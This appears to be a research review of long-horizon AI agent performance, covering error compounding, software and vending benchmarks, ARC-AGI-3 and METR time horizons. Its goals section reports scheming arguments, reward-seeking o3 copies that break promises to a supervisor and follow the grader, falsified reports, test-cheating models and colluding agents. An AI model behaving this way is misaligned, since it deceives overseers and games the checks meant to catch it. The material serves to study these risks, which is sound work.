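Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures as mistakes in carrying out a plan. The models followed the correct method for many moves before going wrong, so they seem to have known it. Small error rates would also produce a sudden collapse as puzzles grow, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. Execution errors would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. An agent that can run code can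 avoid the problem by writing a short program that prints the moves.

In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that took 31 moves but failed a river crossing puzzle that took 11. The longer puzzle was easier because it needed less planning. A simple rule produces every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while the river puzzle requires the solver to try out crossings and notice which ones lead to a dead end.

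Scores on tests of planning have improved quickly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the results on TravelPlanner, where a model must plan a trip of several days within a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. It satisfied individual constraints far more often, but meeting them all at once was hard. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system that combined a model with an external checking program reached about 65%. The checker supplied feedback that the task otherwise lacked.

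Formal planning problems define the starting point, the goal and the permitted actions in a precise language, so a program can check any plan. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. It solved fewer when they replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, which suggests that it partly relied on familiar words. The drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models. Difficulty with formal plans is therefore no longer a good general explanation of why agents fail at long tasks.

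### Inheriting one's own work

Software projects offer a more realistic test, because each change becomes the starting point for the next. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and grouped them into 100 chains. Most chains had three bugs, which affected overlapping parts of the same program. In one condition, the researchers installed the official fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started on the next one. In the other, the agent had to build on its own earlier changes.

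Across seven models and three ways of managing their context, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from the official fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own work.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fixes for earlier bugs | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The top row shows that the later bugs were easier for the model, so harder steps are not the explanation. The first column is a control because the agent has nothing to inherit at that point. Letting agents keep their conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference on average, probably because the damage was in the program itself.

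The difference is smaller for complete chains. When agents started from the official fixes each time, they solved every bug in 20.0% of chains. Since these were separate attempts, that is roughly what the formula from Peng and colleagues would predict for continuous work. The actual figure for continuous work was 17.0%, a residual of only about 0.16. Agents that had fixed everything so far therefore did not do much worse than agents given the official fixes, so most of the drop in per-bug success must come from chains in which the agent had already failed at something.

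Most of the mistakes that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file were omissions. In one chain, the official fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later fix failed because it depended on the missing changes. A human programmer might have left them out too, since the first report didn't mention them. Jin and colleagues accept that hidden requirements like this explain a small portion of the failures. Tests borrowed from existing projects can also be unreliable. According to Peng and colleagues, one audit found that such tests disagreed with a reviewing model's verdict on 32.4% of runs, compared with 1.4% for tests written specially for a benchmark.

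*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sequences by dividing the histories of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes such as a new feature. The score rewards agents for adding the required functions and penalises them for breaking old ones. Models scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the official version of the program. When they had to build on their own work, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%, and no model fully completed more than about 13% of milestones.

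Agents continued to add new functions at a fairly steady rate throughout these sequences, but a growing number of old functions no longer worked, most of them broken by earlier mistakes, and this held down the agents' scores. Around the middle of a sequence, familiarity with the program typically let agents complete each milestone in about 17% fewer turns than agents new to it. Later, debugging took so much effort that this advantage disappeared.

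The record of a run can itself become a problem because it eventually exceeds the model's context. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of project-sized tasks, in which agents passed none of the 71 runs where they compressed their history partway through, but 8.9% of the runs without compression. However, runs that are going badly tend to be longer, so compression might be a symptom of failure. The ChainSWE experiment is more informative because it compared the same models with and without summaries. Building on their own work reduced the agents' success by 33% when they kept the full record and by 40% when they summarised it. Summaries seem to lose useful information, but this reduces success much less than inherited mistakes do.

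Both benchmarks tested models from before July 2026, and newer models may score much higher. The comparisons between conditions are still useful because the same models did well on the same bugs and milestones when someone else had done the earlier work properly.

### A year of simple decisions

An agent may also lose track of what it is doing, even when each decision is easy. Chen and colleagues define coherence as keeping one's actions consistent with a single, developing picture of the goal and the plan. The AI safety company Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench to isolate this ability. In the test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Ordering drinks and setting prices are simple tasks, but the agent has to keep doing them for a very long time.

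Runs of the original 2025 version could exceed 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues write that every model had some runs that went off course when it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. Backlund and Petersson, who designed the test, found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to have been the main cause. A more likely cause is a false belief, such as thinking that a delivery has arrived, that leads to further bad decisions.

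Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year. The agent must negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handle problems such as late deliveries. The main score is the average over five runs. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year.

The latest published results, from August 2026, come from a version in which several agents compete on the same street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That average would be hard to reach if many runs had collapsed, so the best models can probably now run the business for a year without losing track of the task.

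As the test has become more realistic, it has come to measure business sense as well as coherence. An agent can keep perfect track of its stock and still pay too much for it. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which takes bargaining skill, or at least cunning. The difference between $11,182 and $63,000 is therefore a poor measure of incoherence, especially since the larger figure is for an agent without competitors. The share of runs that break down would be a better guide to coherence than the average balance.

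### Where long runs go wrong

Several research groups have read records of agent runs to find where each one went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents working in a command line. Runs in the full collection, including successful ones, averaged about 35 steps. Half of the failed runs contained the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown some outward sign of trouble. The errors were therefore often beyond repair before an observer could have seen them. However, the researchers identified these points in hindsight, and "beyond repair" means only that the agent didn't recover in that run. The models also dated from 2025.

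*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, general computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. The paper counted only wrong decisions that led away from any solution as mistakes, so this result need not contradict the earlier observation that agents often repair their errors. A mistyped command that the agent corrects on the next line would probably not count.

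Mistakes also tended to cluster. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering would appear even if mistakes had no effect on later steps, because a hard task or a weak model produces many wrong steps close together. The controlled experiments are better evidence that one mistake can cause another, because Sinha and colleagues changed only the earlier answers and Jin and colleagues changed only the state of the program.

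Feedback seems to matter more for recovery than the agent's ability to notice its own mistakes. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, often because a failing test revealed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks. The two groups had different tasks and different mixes of models, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The results are consistent with the earlier calculation about reliable checks partway through a task.

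Agents may not correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents that answered questions together. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the end, but the agents acted on it in only seven. When they did change course, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. These figures should be treated with some caution because an AI model did the labelling and no person checked a sample. The study also left out successful runs, where agents are most likely to have noticed and used such evidence.

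Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Restarting from a checkpoint works well when a sound plan goes wrong by accident, but if the plan itself is bad, someone or something has to question it.

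Today's language models are not yet good at finding one another's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained on labelled runs did better. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts by the same agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks. On biology data analysis, which it had never seen in training, success rose only from 50.1% to 53.2%.

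## Experiments on where an AI system's goals come from

In nearly every experiment so far, someone else chose the goal and the network only had to reach it. Suppose a user asks a software agent to make a program's failing tests pass. The agent pursues a given goal if it finds changes that make them pass. It infers a goal that the request left out if it also realises that the user wants a program that works, so deleting the tests would not help. It keeps its goal if it is still fixing those tests 500 turns later instead of tidying file names. It acquires a goal if training leaves it with an aim that nobody chose, such as getting high marks from whatever program scores its work.

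An agent may stick to its instructions for days and never notice that they were badly worded. Researchers have therefore needed one kind of experiment to test whether an agent sticks to its instructions and another to test whether it notices problems with them. They still disagree about what a network must do before it has a goal.

### Whether a text predictor has a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models start without a goal, which he considers the most important thing. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he adopted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a substantive goal because it "doesn't change the world". Predicting the tokens has no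 influence on them.

Sutton also argued that a learner with a goal can find out whether an action was right, because the action either brought reward or didn't. In his view, next-token training shows a model what a person said but doesn't define the right thing to say, so the model has no truth to learn about, and what it absorbs from text can't serve as a head start on real knowledge.

Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning, with episodes one token long and a reward for predicting well. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because under teacher forcing the training text continues the same way whatever the model predicted. A one-token episode therefore has no consequences for the model to aim at.

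What a network learns can differ from its training objective. To predict writers who have goals, a model has to represent those goals to some extent, and once it is writing text, its words affect what happens next. Sutton would probably call this mimicry, since he answered the claim that language models understand the world by saying that they mimic people who do.

Patel's other reply is the strongest for today's systems. Developers add reinforcement learning after the imitation stage and reward outcomes such as a correct proof or a working application, so these systems now have a right thing to do in Sutton's sense. Sutton conceded part of this in the interview. He said that systems that do mathematics "are in some way given that goal to find the proof", though he thinks mathematics is closer to ordinary planning than to learning how the physical world responds.

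Sutton's argument therefore works well against pure next-token training but is much weaker against agents that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. It also concerns having a goal, which is easier than choosing one. Patel grants that language models practise in "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that people picked in advance. But an agent built on Sutton's principles also receives a reward and learns to increase it, so where the reward comes from remains a separate problem. Sutton's main disagreement with the rest of the field may be about when learning should happen. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience.

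### Long episodes and goals beyond them

Joe Carlsmith argued in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs* that even if reinforcement learning gives an AI a goal, training on longer tasks doesn't necessarily give it a longer-term one. He examined whether an AI might behave well during training in order to gain power later, a strategy that makes sense only if the AI cares about what happens after the training episode ends.

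Suppose each training episode lasts a month, and the reward depends on what the AI's actions cause during that month. Training then penalises the AI for ignoring effects that occur in week four, but not for ignoring effects in the following year, because those can't influence the adjustments to the network. If the AI gives up reward this month for the sake of something later, training pushes against that preference. An AI can avoid this by collecting the reward as a way of getting through training with its later goal intact. Reward alone doesn't distinguish this AI from one that cares only about the month.

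In all these respects, a month-long episode is like a five-minute one. Carlsmith still thinks that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An AI trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant effects and becomes better at predicting them. It may also think more about what happens after the episode, which would give it more things that a longer-term goal could be about. He has a further "very hazy" intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that an AI trained to care about a whole month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. "A month" isn't obviously a more complicated deadline than "five minutes", so the argument that caring about everything is simpler than caring up to a deadline doesn't clearly support this intuition.

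Developers might also deliberately give an AI goals that extend beyond its training episodes. A company that wants an AI to raise next year's profits can't run many year-long episodes, so it may reward the AI now for actions that look likely to raise profits later. If this works as intended, the AI learns to pursue the later profits themselves. But it may instead learn to impress whoever judges its actions. The judge may also be unable to distinguish an AI that aims to help the company succeed from one that would accept serious harm to outsiders to achieve this. A reward based on the real consequences could have exposed that difference.

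Evidence on this point is scarce. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote, unprompted, about how its actions might influence its training and future behaviour. In some runs, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. A model can therefore take consequences beyond the episode into account. But Højmark and Newman noticed the behaviour while reading test transcripts, and a written thought may not affect the decision that follows it. GLM-5.3 also seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developer.

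A model might acquire a longer-term goal only after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy of a model could pick up such a goal by chance, or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then pass it to other copies through shared memory. This is a hypothesis, but agents already carry plans between sessions in notes and files, and a goal could spread the same way.

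### Games without instructions

The ability to infer an unstated goal is easier to test, because the experimenter knows what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built partly for this purpose. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player does, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

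The foundation tested the games on people and found that people could solve all of them, usually within a few minutes. It then scored AI agents against the number of actions people needed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the human baseline for each level is an upper median of the players' action counts and that the agent's own count enters the score inversely squared:

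level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that also takes 20 gets full marks, one that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Every exploratory move counts as an action, but reasoning, running code and other internal work do not, so an agent can think without limit before acting.

In March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The March results can therefore no longer be used to argue that language models can't work out goals for themselves.

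Because of the squared penalty, the score reflects both how many levels an agent finishes and how few actions it uses. An agent that finished every level but took about 19% more actions than the baseline would score 70%. So would one that matched the baseline on 70% of the levels and failed the rest, if all levels counted equally. An agent that finished every level with more than ten times the human number of actions would score below 1%. Part of the rise could therefore come from newer models using fewer actions on levels that earlier models could already finish.

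The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, as did much of the improvement in Pac-Man. Better software might help an agent see the grid, remember what it has tried, or work out the goal, and the score doesn't show which. The designers wanted the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If this is right, the scores in March were low partly because the models had trouble reading a grid of numbers as a picture.

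An agent can also win without inferring anything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that doesn't learn. It records every state it has visited and every action it has tried there, then takes the shortest route to an action it hasn't tried. On an early preview of the games, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents based on the best language models of the time. Like the archive that solved Montezuma's Revenge, it searched until it happened to reach the goal.

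The foundation confirmed that purely random play almost never gets past the first level, even in a million steps, but an organised search might still succeed. The squared penalty for extra actions would lower such a search's score sharply. A near-human action count on an unfamiliar game is therefore much better evidence that a system has inferred the goal than a list of completed levels.

The foundation calls this ability "goal-setting" and describes it as choosing a target without explicit instructions. But each game's designer chose its winning condition, and an agent earns points only by meeting that condition. An agent that decided to make symmetrical patterns instead would score zero, however skilfully it made them. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether an agent can discover somebody else's goal, and the models that take it have already been trained extensively to finish whatever task they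 encounter.

### Keeping a goal

An agent may lose a goal it once had. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions over time. The paper compares agents with a neutral baseline in two situations, one where the agent's surroundings contain competing goals and one where the agent must pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the original one. For example, an agent might have to earn money first so that it can later pay to reduce pollution. If it has drifted, it will keep earning money when it should be spending it on reducing pollution.

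All the agents drifted more from their goals when the task required them to adapt over a long period and someone was pressuring them to change course. Some models kept to their goals much better than others. Further tests suggested that agents drifted because they tended to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that this tendency grew as they accumulated more text. This is similar to the self-conditioning effect in the addition experiment, where a history full of wrong sums led to more wrong sums.

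If pattern-matching is the cause, "drift" may be a slightly misleading name. An agent that keeps earning money may have replaced its goal, forgotten it, or be repeating the pattern of its last hundred actions, and all three look the same in the record of its choices. A reminder should help an agent that has forgotten its goal but not one that has replaced it. Because the goal came from a few lines of text, the experiment measures how well the agent keeps following written instructions. It provides little evidence about any aims that training may have built into the network.

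*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) followed up this work using the code that Arike and colleagues had published, and its subtitle still contains the warning that "Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals". The context also holds an agent's instructions, so the same text has to preserve the goal and is a source of pressure against it.

An agent might also fail without pursuing any other goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether AI failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. For a numerical answer, the standard division is:

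average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 120 has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias. A model that says 80 half the time and 120 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

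Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. This fits the earlier account of compounding errors, since small random mistakes would drive two initially identical runs further apart the longer they last. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and the researchers concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

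A model can become more incoherent by this measure as it improves. If its squared bias falls from 300 to 50 while its variance stays at 100, its total error drops from 400 to 150, but the incoherent share rises from 25% to 67%. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning and scattered answers. Consistency is also different from having a goal, since a model with one false belief about chemistry will repeat the same mistake without pursuing anything, and an agent with a firm goal but poor skills will fail in a different way on each attempt.

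The result is some evidence against the idea that long-running agents fail because they methodically pursue the wrong goal. It covers the failures of models in 2026 on measurable tasks, and it can't rule out a goal that affects behavior only rarely.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also give a network a goal its designers never intended. In a 2022 experiment, an agent earned a reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Its behaviour in training had been perfect, so the researchers could see what it had learned only by changing the situation.

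For a language model, one such unintended aim is reward itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. An agent in a boat-racing game did this by circling to collect points, without any concept of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably. For example, it might decide not to rig a program's tests because it reasons that the grader would probably catch it.

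Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing what models believed about the grader. They worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and at OpenAI, so they could use saved copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from four stages of its reinforcement learning. These copies had received no safety training.

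The researchers trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one version of this invented world, OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. In the other version, these preferences were swapped. The documents described what each side liked but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers then gave the copies the same programming tasks and checked whether each one followed the grader's preference or the users'.

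The documents must describe a grader and a user with conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one side's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the correct answer for each. The method usually identified it, except that the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

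On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later copies of o3 followed the grader more than earlier copies did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, so later copies had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

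| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set didn't make it more dishonest. After it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In another test, where the copies had to decide whether to falsify a report, the grader's preferences affected the late copy much more than the early one.

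Someone reading the models' reasoning would probably have missed much of this. On a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late copies both wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their runs.

A further check compared another model, the open model gpt-oss-120b, with a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a set of short tasks, changing the grader's preference shifted the original model's style by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, also an open model, the figures were 2 and 15.

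Højmark and colleagues have good evidence that this o3 run made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. But the evidence comes from one run of one model family, and the version released to users had also been through safety training. The tasks were mostly short programming tasks, so the results don't show what such a model would do over a week of work. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. The aim of scoring well also normally ends when the scoring ends, so it isn't yet a goal beyond the episode in Carlsmith's sense.

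The effect may not be general, either. In December 2026, vigji tried the same approach in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different to produce it. Or the test may not have worked, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, it is safest to say that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, not that it usually does.

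### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

When a model learns the wrong goal, developers often vary the training. For example, if the coin is sometimes on the left, an agent that always runs to the right will lose reward. This method works less well against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well wherever the coin is.

More varied training tasks might even make things worse by encouraging the model to work out what the grader will reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training episodes. If they all use one kind of task, the model can practise a trick that suits only that task 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, the model can practise each such trick only ten times, but it can practise working out what the grader will reward in all 10,000 episodes.

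*Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model. Reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. When initial frequency and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where this reasoning dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in how often the AI system initially reasons about reward therefore requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

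In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general account of how traits spread. It quantifies the pressures that make any trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it on several training set-ups and hope such measurements will let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

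The idea resembles natural selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to predict how common a behaviour will be after reinforcement learning from how common it was before and how much advantage it had under the reward. The report fits its equation for rising reward on a single run and then applies it to 318 runs, where predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. Even a small advantage can make a rare trait common. If a trait appears in one attempt in 1,000 and each round of training raises its odds by 10%, it will appear in half of all attempts after about 73 rounds.

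The Beam results support the general approach, but they concern rewards and habits such as heavy formatting, some of which the developers used their predictions to suppress. They don't test whether variety produces reward-seeking. Such a test would train the same model with the same amount of computation on few and on many kinds of task, then measure its sensitivity to the grader. The selection argument also applies to anything else useful in many environments, such as arithmetic or checking one's work, so variety should spread these too. Whether reward-seeking gains most depends on how often it appears at the start and how much it adds to the score of a model that is already trying to do the task properly.

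## Timed comparisons between AI agents and human experts

METR's time horizon compares AI models with people, whereas most of the experiments so far compare models with one another or with themselves under changed conditions. It has become the best-known measure of how well AI performs long tasks, but readers often misinterpret it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds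 in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

An agent then attempts each task six times. To summarise the results, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

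Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Fitting the model gives α, which reflects the agent's general ability, and β, which sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the task length at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR compares its experts to a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

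METR also tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. This only partly answers the earlier objection that measuring tasks by expert time equates renaming files with writing a difficult letter when they take equally long.

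### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In METR's initial data, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of that drop came from the change in tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The following table gives some of the January results and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after joining METR.

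| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

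In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low. METR's next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

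A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. At the ends of the interval, it would grow about fivefold or about fiftyfold. Growth is very fast in each case, but the data leave a lot of room for disagreement about when agents will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The compounding formula from earlier has a version for time. In a 2025 essay, Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success would then decline like a radioactive substance with a half-life equal to the 50% horizon h:

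p = 2^(−t/h)

This constant-failure-rate model has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long. METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured value was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the results came out. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were further from the prediction. The 50% horizon was 14.5 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes, but the measured value was 63 minutes.

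The problem is visible in the shape of the whole curve. The middle column below comes from a logistic curve drawn through GPT-5's two measured points.

| Task length for a person | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 87% | 93% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% | 6% |

Compared with the constant-rate prediction, GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on long ones. Differences between tasks can produce this pattern even if the agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half suit it badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The 50% horizon for the mixture is about 118 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, which is the same as GPT-5's.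 The agent fails some of the unsuitable tasks even when they are short, and nearly all its successes on tasks of several hours or more come from the suitable ones.

Repeated runs support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50% chance of success, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI systems, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if task length alone determined the chance of success.

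This affects how much users gain by retrying a task. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, at least one of six would succeed 98% of the time. If the agent always fails on a third of the tasks, six attempts at each can't get it through more than two thirds of them. The pattern also suggests that many failures on METR's tasks come from something specific the agent can't do, rather than from small errors that accumulate. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so success still falls with length.

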